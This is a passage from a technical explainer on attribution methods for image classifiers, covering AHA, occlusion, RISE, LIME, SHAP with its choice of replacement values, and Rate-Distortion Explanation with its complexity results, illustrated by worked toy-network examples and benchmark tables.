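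A ranking is difficult to train because it changes in jumps. Raising a cell's relevance slightly usually leaves the order unchanged, so the slope is zero. Schinagl and colleagues therefore use a soft ranking, in which a cell can be, for example, 80% in first place and 20% in second. Removing "the top cell" then removes 80% of one cell and 20% of another, and these shares change gradually with the relevance scores. Randomly changing the grid's size and position makes the explainer less likely to exploit a particular layout.

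They tested the method on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. For each of three replacement images, the table gives the average probability during insertion minus the average during deletion, so higher is better. TIS and ViT-CX mask groups of image tokens, and MDA searches for the best order of removal for each photograph. "Refined" means that the explainer took three extra training steps on the photograph being explained.

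| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.227 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.251 |
| ViT-CX | 0.378 | 0.399 | 0.412 | 0.860 |
| MDA | 0.443 | 0.460 | 0.464 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.504 | 0.016 |
| AHA, refined | 0.493 | 0.518 | 0.571 | 0.547 |

These methods rank in the same order with all three replacements, but not on every measure. When Schinagl and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its map and recorded how much the class probability dropped, TIS did better than ViT-CX with black and blurred replacements and worse with the mean colour.

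Without refinement, AHA is about 70 times as fast as TIS and slightly less accurate. With refinement, it is the most accurate method and takes half as long as TIS. But its training objective closely approximates the test in the table, so its good result there partly reflects what it was trained to do. On ROAD, a related test that fills the gaps with noisy estimates, AHA without refinement still scored higher than TIS (0.555 against 0.543). On MAS, which also takes the size of the relevance scores into account, it scored lower than MDA (0.471 against 0.497).

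A more serious concern is that the explainer produces the unrefined map without running the classifier on the photograph. Schinagl and colleagues retrained the classifier on pictures of sunglasses with a small white circle added, until it relied on the circle. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, still marked the usual features of sunglasses. The circle appeared only as refinement steps used the retrained classifier. An unrefined map is a prediction about the classifier the explainer was trained on, and it can miss the kind of fault that people use relevance maps to find.

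### The cost in runs of the classifier

For a photograph n pixels on a side, a square patch of side s and a step of t pixels, occlusion needs one run per position and one for the original:

runs = ((n − s)/t + 1)² + 1

Petsiuk and colleagues used patches 64 pixels wide and steps of 8 pixels for their comparison with RISE, which takes 21² + 1 = 442 runs. Non-overlapping patches 16 pixels wide would take 197 runs, and covering one pixel at a time would take 50,177.

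| Method | Runs | Typical number |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | ((n − s)/t + 1)² + 1 | 197 to 442 |
| RISE | one per mask | 4,000 for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet-50 |
| Optimised mask | one forward and one backward per step | 300 of each |
| Fixed-area masks | the same, for every area | 6 × 1,600 = 9,600 of each |

The grid doesn't set the number of runs for RISE, but a finer grid needs more masks for an equally steady map, and halving the sampling noise takes four times as many masks. The runs for occlusion and RISE are independent, so a computer can process them in batches, while the steps of an optimisation must run in sequence. AHA shifts computation to training, which took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Including training, unrefined AHA takes less total time than MDA after about 1,200 maps and less than TIS after about 14,000.

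### Access to the model and the meaning of absence

Occlusion and RISE need no access to the weights, so they work with any classifier that returns a score, including a decision tree or a model behind a commercial interface. Fong and Vedaldi also describe their method as suitable for any black box, but both their search and the training of AHA use gradients through the classifier. AHA also requires representative training data and a new explainer for each classifier, although an explainer trained for a similar network can be a good starting point.

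These methods don't need the network's weights, but they do need a replacement value that means the feature is absent. Zero works for a word count, where it means that the word doesn't occur. It doesn't mean absence for a patient's blood pressure, and for a pixel it is only a colour. Abhishek and Kamath add that, because networks are nonlinear, the result holds only for the exact features removed and the change made to them. Anyone who publishes an occlusion map should therefore report the size of the patch and what covered it.

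## LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides random parts of an input and records the classifier's resulting scores. RISE averages such scores, while LIME fits a linear model to the data and uses its coefficients as relevance scores. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) can use a similar regression, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payment.

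### How LIME makes a map

For a photograph, LIME takes five steps:

1. Divide the picture into d segments, which are patches of similar colour.
2. Make n copies of the picture. In each copy, keep a random selection of the segments and replace every other segment with a flat colour, by default its own average colour.
3. Run the classifier on each copy k and record its score yₖ.
4. Give each copy a weight πₖ, which is larger if the copy keeps more of the picture.
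5. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which segments are present, and use its coefficients as the map.

Let zₖᵢ be 1 if copy k keeps segment i, and 0 if it doesn't. The fit chooses an intercept β₀ and coefficients β₁ to β_d that minimise

Σₖ πₖ · (yₖ − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢ·zₖᵢ)²

usually with a small penalty on large coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, give the default weight as

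πₖ = exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D = 1 − √(share of segments kept)

The kernel width ν is normally 0.25. At this width, an unchanged copy has a weight of 1, a copy that keeps half of the segments has a weight of 0.50, and one that keeps a quarter has a weight of 0.14.

The small network at (1, 2, 1) has three features, and 0 can stand for a missing one. The eight possible copies have the scores listed earlier for RISE. If all eight have equal weight, the best fit is

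f ≈ 0.25 + 0.5·z₁ + 0.5·z₂ + 0.5·z₃

so the map is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). LIME gives x₁ and x₂ credit that occlusion does not, because some of its copies remove both. With all features present, however, the fitted formula gives 1.75, while the network's score is 1.5. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the score.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to inspect directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words of any product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They then deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 pictures in which all of the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the LIME maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The maps clearly helped, though a classifier's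 reliance on snow is easy to spot because snow fills whole segments.

### Kernel width and segment size

Changing the kernel width alone gives the small network quite different maps:

| Kernel width | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With a narrow kernel, only the full input and the copies with one feature missing have much influence on the fit. LIME then gives the same map as occlusion. A wider kernel also gives weight to the copies missing both x₁ and x₂.

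The kernel has less influence when there are many segments. The standard image program keeps each segment with a probability of 50%, so nearly every copy keeps about half of them. With 200 segments, about 95% of the copies keep between 43% and 57%, and their weights only range from 0.39 to 0.62. Copies close to the original practically never occur. Even with 50 segments, the chance of keeping 45 or more is about two in a billion. The map is therefore much less local than LIME's name suggests. (The original paper describes a different scheme, which first draws the number of features to keep and so produces copies at every level.)

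Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, show how the number of segments affects LIME's map for a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a hyena with 99.5% probability. They divided the photograph into 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments and used 1,000 altered copies each time. With 50 segments, some regions of the map stood out as more important than others. As the number of segments rose, the coefficients became smaller and more alike, and the map became harder to interpret. The copies' scores also became nearly equal, so the regression had little variation from which to estimate each segment's importance. This is probably because small segments are nearly uniform in colour, so filling half of them with their average colours hardly changes the picture.

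To fix this, Rashid and colleagues draw the number of kept segments k evenly from 0 to d, then multiply each copy's weight by (d + 1)·C(d, k)/2^d to correct for the change, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments out of d. They report that this improves the maps. It is surprising that this helps much, because the correction removes most of the influence of the added copies. With 50 segments, a copy that keeps 40 segments counts thousands of times less than one that keeps 25.

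Larger segments avoid flat scores but make the map coarser, since every pixel in a segment gets the same relevance. The segment boundaries can also be wrong. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic segmentation works badly on noisy pictures, partly hidden objects and patterns such as zebra stripes, and that noise can change which areas LIME marks. Its method lets users draw the segments by hand. This helps if they know which parts belong together, but it makes the map depend on their choices.

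### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. Applied to a classifier, the players are the features, and v(S) is again the output with only the features in S present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when i joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if all the features arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect on arrival.

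In the small network, with the baseline (0, 0, 0), whichever of x₁ and x₂ comes first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 0.5. x₃ always adds 0.5. The map is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which sums to f = 1.5.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule for v with four properties, which correspond to the completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry axioms of Integrated Gradients. Symmetry here covers any features with interchangeable effects on v, even if their values differ, as those of x₁ and x₂ do. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which the small network can illustrate. Its value function is

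v = [x₁ present] + [x₂ present] − [both present] + 0.5·[x₃ present]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The properties require each term to be split equally among the features it names. So x₁ gets 1 from the first term and −1/2 from the third, which makes 1/2. Any value function can be written as a sum of such terms, so no other rule is possible. The theorem takes v as given, however, and doesn't determine how to compute the output when features are absent.

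Integrated Gradients gave (1/3, 2/3, 1/2) for the same input and baseline because it raises all the features together gradually. The Shapley value switches each feature on completely, so either x₁ or x₂ alone is enough to produce their full joint effect. If x₂ were 200, Integrated Gradients would give it 200/201 of that effect, while the Shapley value would still give it half. Both calculations are correct. Proportional credit seems reasonable if the two inputs are amounts of the same thing, and equal credit if each is either present or absent.

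LIME with a very wide kernel gives the same map as the Shapley value here, but the two methods differ when more features interact. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is bright. If the shape spans p segments, LIME gives each segment about 1/2^(p−1), while each Shapley value is 1/p. With four segments, LIME gives each 1/8, for a total of 0.5, while each Shapley value is 1/4.

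They also compared LIME with Integrated Gradients summed over each segment. For a linear model, the two methods agree exactly. For InceptionV3, a deep image network, they took the five highest-scoring segments from each method and divided the number of segments on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.35. Identical lists would score 1, and randomly chosen lists would score about 0.05. For a network with one hidden layer, the average was 0.99.

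### KernelSHAP and its relatives

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found the weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values. For a copy that keeps k of the d features, the weight is

π = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

This method, called KernelSHAP, gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy that keeps one or nine of ten features, and a weight of 0.0014 to a copy that keeps five. LIME's kernel instead gives the smallest weights to copies that keep very few features.

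The formula divides by zero when a copy keeps nothing or everything, so KernelSHAP requires the linear model to match the network exactly on these two copies. In the small network, this means that the intercept must be 0 and the three coefficients must add up to 1.5. The other six copies each have a weight of 1/3. For the map (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the linear model is 0.5 too low on four of them and exact on the other two, and no other map that meets the conditions fits better.

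Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2^d subsets, because each subset's value affects the result and in general can't be worked out from the others. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, which Sarpong and Commey regard as roughly the practical limit. Fifty segments have about 10¹⁵, so KernelSHAP uses a sample of subsets.

Faster versions use the structure of the model:

- **Linear SHAP** multiplies each weight of a linear model by the difference between the feature and its mean, assuming that the features are independent.
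- **TreeSHAP** computes exact Shapley values for collections of decision trees. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of with 2^d.
- **DeepSHAP** passes DeepLIFT's average slopes backwards through a network.
- **GradientSHAP** computes the same average as expected gradients.

Despite their names, the last two don't generally return the Shapley values defined above. Sarpong and Commey call DeepSHAP exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, but this is false for the small network, where DeepLIFT's average slopes give (1/3, 2/3, 1/2) instead of the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

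### Sampling noise

LIME and KernelSHAP choose their copies at random, so two runs on the same picture can give different maps. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because it weights the copies by similarity. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this uncertainty cannot safely be ignored. Rashid and colleagues averaged ten runs for each map of the hyena.

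Averaging LIME's coefficients over several runs may be necessary because, by a rough estimate, their sampling error can exceed the average coefficient. If copies keep each segment with 50% probability and have equal weight, the standard error of a coefficient is about 2s/√n, where n is the number of copies and s is the typical distance between the scores and the linear fit. Suppose a class probability of 1 is spread over 100 segments, so that the average coefficient is 0.01. If s is 0.2, the default 1,000 copies give a standard error of 0.013, and many segments would change rank from one run to the next.

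Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies n grows, but their guarantee requires n to be proportional to d⁷·e^(4/ν²). At the default kernel width, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. This worst-case bound is far too conservative for choosing n, but it suggests that more segments and narrower kernels both require more copies.

Shapley values can also be estimated by drawing random orders of arrival. In the small network, each order gives x₁ either 1 or 0, so the standard error after M orders is 0.5/√M, or 0.05 for 100 orders. The contributions of x₁ and x₂ add up to exactly 1 in every order, so any error in the estimate for x₁ is matched by an opposite error in the estimate for x₂. The estimates therefore always sum to 1.5, and the noise shows up when the calculation is repeated with a different random seed, not when the sum is checked.

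### How to replace an absent feature

The earlier calculations set absent features to 0. SHAP usually replaces them with values drawn from the data and averages the model's outputs, but researchers disagree about how to draw those values. *Marginal* replacement draws them regardless of the present features' values, while *conditional* replacement draws them only from cases that match the present features' values. The two methods give the same result if the features are independent.

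Marginal replacement can create impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person recorded as never married may receive the relationship "husband" from someone else's record. Conditional replacement avoids this, but it can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with the model f = x₁ and data in which x₁ and x₂ are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. At (1, 1), knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so conditioning on x₂ alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Both features therefore get a conditional Shapley value of 0.25, although f ignores x₂.

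A second model, f = x₁ + 10·x₂·(1 − x₁), gives the same outputs as the first for (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs that occur, but outputs 10 for the impossible input (0, 1).

| Model | Marginal, at (1, 1) | Conditional, at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x₁ + 10·x₂·(1 − x₁) | (−2, 2.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The marginal values show that the two models use x₂ differently. But the large numbers for the second model come entirely from an input that never occurs. The conditional values measure how informative the features are about the output, so they can't distinguish between the models.

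Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement by treating the inputs as causes of the model's output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world features. Setting an input by hand to find its effect leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, as marginal replacement does. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) adds that marginal replacement preserves the dependencies among the absent features and breaks only their links to the present ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement but approximated it by assuming independence, which amounts to marginal replacement. Janzing and colleagues reject that definition and consider the approximation correct.

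Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional replacement in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted a copy to depend less on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The average marginal score for sex fell to zero in the adjusted network, while the conditional scores stayed similar. Frye and colleagues regard the zero as misleading because the adjusted network treats people nearly the same. In Janzing and colleagues' view, a score near zero is correct if the network no longer uses that input. The conditional score seems more useful for auditing discrimination, since other features can stand in for sex, but it doesn't show which inputs to change.

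Their second experiment is harder for defenders of marginal replacement to answer. They generated records whose 20 features were all close to 0 or all close to 1, except in the outliers, where the first five features were close to the opposite value. A model detected every outlier, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal replacement failed on about a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and on two-thirds when they had the most. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement mixed values from different records, which created new outliers and distorted its scores. The task was unfavourable to marginal replacement because outliers were defined as records that broke the usual correlations.

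*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that sets feature values directly, as marginal replacement does, but evaluates the model only on inputs that a second classifier classifies as realistic. In the two-feature example, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are realistic, so the method gives the same map as conditioning and again credits x₂ in the model f = x₁. The method can help only if some of the new feature combinations are realistic.

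### What the methods assume

Like occlusion and RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP need only the classifier's outputs. They assume the outputs remain meaningful when parts of the input are missing. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that a model can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones. When this happens, LIME and SHAP maps can be misleading.

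LIME also assumes that a sum of separate effects describes the classifier well enough near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the result with the map. Shapley values don't require the classifier to be additive, but they still reduce joint effects to one number per feature. A model that added 0.5 for each feature present would have the same map, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

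Marginal replacement needs only a sample of data and suits features that vary independently. Conditional replacement requires estimating how the features depend on one another, which is difficult for photographs. For conditional replacement, Frye and colleagues train a second network that either generates the missing values or predicts v(S) directly.

Both methods also depend on choosing features that can explain the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so switching segments on and off can't explain the decision.

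## Rate-Distortion Explanation

Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE) looks for a small set of features that is enough to keep the score close to its original value while the other features take random values. Shapley values, by contrast, divide the score among the features. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed RDE in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. They object that the field had no formal definition of relevance and mostly judged maps against human intuition, so they define relevance before computing it.

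Choose a set S of features and keep their values from the input x. Draw all the other features at random from a reference distribution, which gives a new input y. The expected distortion of S is half the mean squared change in the score:

D(S) = average of ½·(f(x) − f(y))² over random y

The lower the distortion, the closer S comes to determining the score on its own. The rate function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε:

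R(ε) = min |S| over all sets S with D(S) ≤ ε

The terms "rate" and "distortion" come from lossy data compression, where the rate is the length of the compressed description and the distortion is the error after decompression. Here S is the compressed description, and the distortion is the error in the class score, not in the picture.

Because the change is squared, a rise in the score counts as much as a fall. For example, f = x₁ − x₂ equals 1 at (2, 1). If each free feature becomes 0 half of the time, keeping only x₁ fixed leaves the score at 1 or raises it to 2, so the distortion is 0.25. A set with zero distortion must include x₂, even though x₂ lowers the score. A relevant set can therefore contain evidence against the class, and the map does not distinguish it from evidence for the class.

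### The small network

Suppose each free feature of the input (1, 2, 1) keeps its original value or becomes 0, with probability 1/2 each. If S is {x₁}, the first term stays at its maximum, because x₁ alone is enough to reach it. The score falls by 0.5 when x₃ becomes 0, which happens half the time, so the distortion is ½ × ½ × 0.5² = 0.0625. If S is {x₃}, the score falls by 1 when x₁ and x₂ both become 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the distortion is ½ × ¼ × 1² = 0.125.

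| Features kept | Distortion |
|---|---|
| none | 0.25 |
| x₁ | 0.0625 |
| x₂ | 0.0625 |
| x₃ | 0.125 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.0625 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0 |
| all | 0 |

Zero distortion requires keeping two features, so R(0) = 2. If we allow a distortion of 0.0625, keeping x₁ or x₂ alone is enough. The gradient map and occlusion both give these two features a score of zero, and give their only nonzero score to x₃, the worst single feature to keep.

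The result depends on the reference distribution. If the free values came from data in which x₁ and x₂ are never below 1, the first term would always be at its maximum, and fixing x₃ alone would give zero distortion.

### When several sets are equally small

At zero distortion, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃} are equally good answers. A map of the first set leaves x₂ blank, so a reader may conclude that x₂ is irrelevant, although it could replace x₁ without loss. A blank region in an RDE map therefore means only that the marked regions were sufficient without it. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the map may mark one ear and leave the other blank.

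Averaging the two sets gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), which assigns x₁ and x₂ equal relevance but no longer shows that either one is enough. The smallest sets also depend on the tolerance, since x₃ belongs to both at ε = 0 and to neither at ε = 0.0625.

Logicians face the same problem with classifiers that have only yes-or-no inputs. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of input values that guarantees the decision. Its complete reason combines all the sufficient reasons for a decision, which avoids choosing one arbitrarily, but the list can be very long.

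### Why the smallest set is hard to find

The table for the small network has eight rows. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, it would have 2⁷⁸⁴. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) examine whether there is a way to avoid going through the whole table. They study classifiers whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, and set each free input independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability. A set of inputs is δ-relevant if keeping it preserves the output with probability at least δ, which is the same as a distortion of at most (1 − δ)/2. The decision problem is whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists.

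Complexity theory sorts such problems into classes:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- **NP** contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability: can the variables of a logical formula be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true? Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most researchers doubt.
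- **PP** contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all possible settings make a formula true. Counting them one by one can take astronomically long.
- **NP^PP** contains the problems for which an algorithm could check a proposed solution in polynomial time if it got the answers to PP problems for free.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the decision problem is NP^PP-complete for every δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. This means the problem is in NP^PP and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class.

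The problem is hard because there are many sets to search and each one takes a lot of work to check. Sampling greatly reduces the work of checking if we only need to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall below δ − γ. In that case, 2·ln(3)/γ² random fillings, rounded up, give the right answer with probability at least 2/3. For γ = 0.1, that is 220 runs of the classifier, however many pixels the image has.

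The search stays hard even if the set can be somewhat larger than the smallest. Keeping all d features is always a valid answer, and that set is at most d times as large as the smallest. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. Sampling can often estimate Shapley values, but it doesn't help with this search because an average over random sets doesn't identify a particular set.

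#### The reduction from satisfiability

The proof builds a classifier from a logical formula so that finding a small relevant set would reveal whether the formula can be true. For example, the formula could have 10 variables, with δ = 0.9.

1. Give the classifier seven inputs for each variable, and count the variable as true only if all seven are 1.
2. Add 10,001 more inputs, which we can call switches.
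3. Let the classifier output 1 if the formula is true or if all the switches are 1.
4. Ask for a relevant set at the input where everything is 1. The output there is 1 because all the switches are on.

A variable is true if its seven inputs are kept and almost always false if they are left free, because seven uniformly random bits are all 1 with probability 1/128. Choosing which inputs to keep therefore amounts to choosing which variables are true.

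If some choice makes the formula true, keeping the inputs of its true variables takes at most 70 features. The output then stays at 1 with probability at least 1 − 10/128, or about 92%. If no choice makes the formula true, only the switches can hold the output at 1. Leaving even one switch free lowers the probability to 50%, so the smallest relevant set has 10,001 features.

An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 would return at most 7,000 features in the satisfiable case and at least 10,001 in the unsatisfiable case, so it would solve satisfiability. Adding more switches rules out larger factors in the same way.

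ReLU networks of moderate size can compute such classifiers, so the result covers neural networks. But it is a worst-case result, and image classifiers used in practice are unlike the example with 10,001 switches. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people routinely solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. They conclude that anything better than a heuristic (a method without guarantees) would need further restrictions on the problem. According to *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), researchers still understand poorly which types of model allow efficient explanations.

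### A mask instead of a set

The heuristic of Macdonald and colleagues replaces the set with a mask s whose entries lie between 0 and 1. It mixes the input with a random filling n and minimises the distortion plus a penalty on the size of the mask:

y = s·x + (1 − s)·n
minimise D(s) + λ·Σᵢ sᵢ

This resembles the preservation game for optimised masks, but it has no smoothness penalty and keeps the score constant instead of high.

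In the small network, the best mask is (0, 0.5, 1 − 8λ) for any λ up to 1/8. It uses x₂ instead of x₁ because half of x₂ is enough to fill the first term, even though the two features are equally good as members of a set. The score of x₃ depends entirely on the penalty, so x₃ ranks first at λ = 0.05, where the mask is (0, 0.5, 0.6), but x₂ ranks first at λ = 0.1, where the mask is (0, 0.5, 0.2). Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* that the values of an RDE mask don't add up to the model's output, because the method doesn't estimate contributions.

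#### Passing averages through the layers

The program has to compute the distortion at every step of the search. Its formula splits into two parts:

D(s) = ½·(f(x) − mean of f(y))² + ½·(variance of f(y))

One could estimate both parts by sampling. Macdonald and colleagues instead pass means and variances through the network, a technique called assumed density filtering. At each layer it treats the incoming values as normally distributed (Gaussian), computes the mean and variance of the outputs, and treats those as normally distributed too. For a ReLU whose input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output has the mean

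σ·φ(μ/σ) + μ·Φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point.

The *diagonal* version tracks only the variance of each unit and assumes that units in the same layer are uncorrelated. The *low-rank* version also approximately tracks how they vary together. When x₁ and x₃ in the small network are kept and x₂ is either 0 or 2, the units h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together. Their difference is always 1, so the true distortion is 0. The diagonal version adds their variances, about 0.96 and 0.75, and estimates a distortion of 0.86. Tracking the correlation lowers the estimate to 0.01. The diagonal version misses the saturation because saturation in this network comes from one unit cancelling the other.

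### The relevance-ordering test

To compare RDE with other methods, Macdonald and colleagues start from a completely random image and restore the original pixels in order of relevance, breaking ties at random. They record the distortion along the way and average it over many random fillings. A good map makes the distortion fall quickly. On the small network, with the same coin flips as before, the test gives these results:

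| Order of restoring | Maps with this order | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, then x₁ or x₂ | Gradient, occlusion | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | Integrated Gradients, RDE with λ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | Positive-only propagation rule | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |

With λ = 0.05, RDE restores x₃ first and does no better than the gradient map. So although RDE is designed to find small sufficient sets, it can do worse than Integrated Gradients in this test if the penalty doesn't suit the number of features restored.

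The experiments used 50 images, five per class, from each of two datasets. For MNIST, the network classified 99% of the digits correctly, and each image had 512 random fillings. For STL-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, a VGG-16 network reached 93.5% accuracy, and each image had 64 fillings. The fillings for the RDE objective came from a normal distribution fitted to the training data. The experiments compared RDE with layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, SHAP and LIME.

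On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for RDE. Its map of a 6 marked an area at the top of the digit that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. The diagonal and low-rank versions of RDE gave similar maps. On STL-10 they differed more, and the low-rank maps showed finer detail, for example in a dog's face.

On STL-10, RDE's distortion also fell fastest at first, but it was not the lowest throughout. Macdonald and colleagues explain that the method produces sparse maps and isn't designed for large sets of pixels. Ties probably contribute, since pixels with equal scores are restored in random order. The settings also may not have been the best, because the team tuned them on a single image per dataset.

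### A fixed budget

The penalty λ sets the size of the mask only indirectly. In *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) fix a budget k instead and minimise D(s) among the masks whose entries add up to at most k. They use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 that repeats three steps:

1. Compute the slope of the distortion with respect to each entry of the mask.
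2. Build a second mask v, with a 1 for each of the k features whose slopes are most negative and a 0 for the rest.
3. Move the current mask part of the way towards v.

The new mask is a weighted average of two masks that respect the budget, so it respects the budget too.

For the small network with k = 1, starting from an empty mask, the slopes are −0.31, −0.63 and −0.19, so the first step goes towards x₂. The best mask is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Its distortion is 0.016, well below the 0.0625 from selecting any single whole feature. The mask can include two features because the budget limits the sum of its entries, not the number of features.

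A mask found for one budget does well in the ordering test at that budget but less well at others. The 2021 paper offers two remedies. The *multi-rate* version solves the problem for several budgets and averages the masks, so features that appear in many of them rank highest. The *ordering* version searches directly for the order with the lowest average distortion over all set sizes. It needs a table with one row and one column per feature, which is too large for colour photographs, so the team ran it only on MNIST.

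All the RDE versions clearly beat the competing methods on MNIST, and the ordering version did best overall. On STL-10, the multi-rate version combined 15 budgets, from 2,000 to 50,000 of the 150,528 features, and beat the original RDE at every set size. Its distortion didn't fall steadily as the set grew from 30% to 70% of the features, probably because the largest budget was only 33%. Speed seems less of a problem for RDE than for many other optimised masks. In one MNIST example the masks looked the same after 50 steps as after 200, and Macdonald and colleagues report that a few steps take only seconds.

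### Realistic fillings

Filling the masked parts of an input with random noise produces inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, therefore trained a second network to fill those parts with plausible values. They applied it to a classifier of musical instruments, with a mask over the frequencies of each note. For one guitar note, the classifier relied strongly on frequencies between 30 and 60 Hz. Some frequencies mattered even though their strength was close to zero, which suggests that the classifier also used the absence of sound.

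They also reduced the mask to two entries, one for the strength of all the frequencies (the magnitude) and one for their timing (the phase), and fitted it to all the notes of an instrument. The fitted values for magnitude and phase were 0.0 and 0.999 for guitars, 1.0 and 0.0 for strings, and only 0.005 and 0.217 for mallet instruments. The mallet values were low because replacing the whole signal changed the classifier's mallet score so little that keeping anything was hardly worth the penalty, so they don't mean that the classifier used neither magnitude nor phase.

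In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) argue against generated fillings because a generator may always add a car next to a traffic light. If the mask then leaves out the car, one can't tell whether the car was unimportant or merely easy for the generator to predict. They prefer simple noise, even though it makes the pictures unrealistic. The choice resembles the one between marginal and conditional replacement for Shapley values.

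CartoonX applies the mask to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. Wavelets describe a picture as a sum of patterns at different scales, so a few coefficients can cover a large smooth area, while edges need many. In the resulting simplified picture, only the details that the classifier needs stay sharp. For example, a network had labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the simplified picture he seems to be holding a baby. Some other results were impossible to interpret. CartoonX took 45 seconds per image, compared with 34 for RDE on pixels and 0.48 for Integrated Gradients.

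*An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images* (2024) uses pixel masks to explain a network that classifies images of the cervix as high or low risk.

### A test that matches the objective

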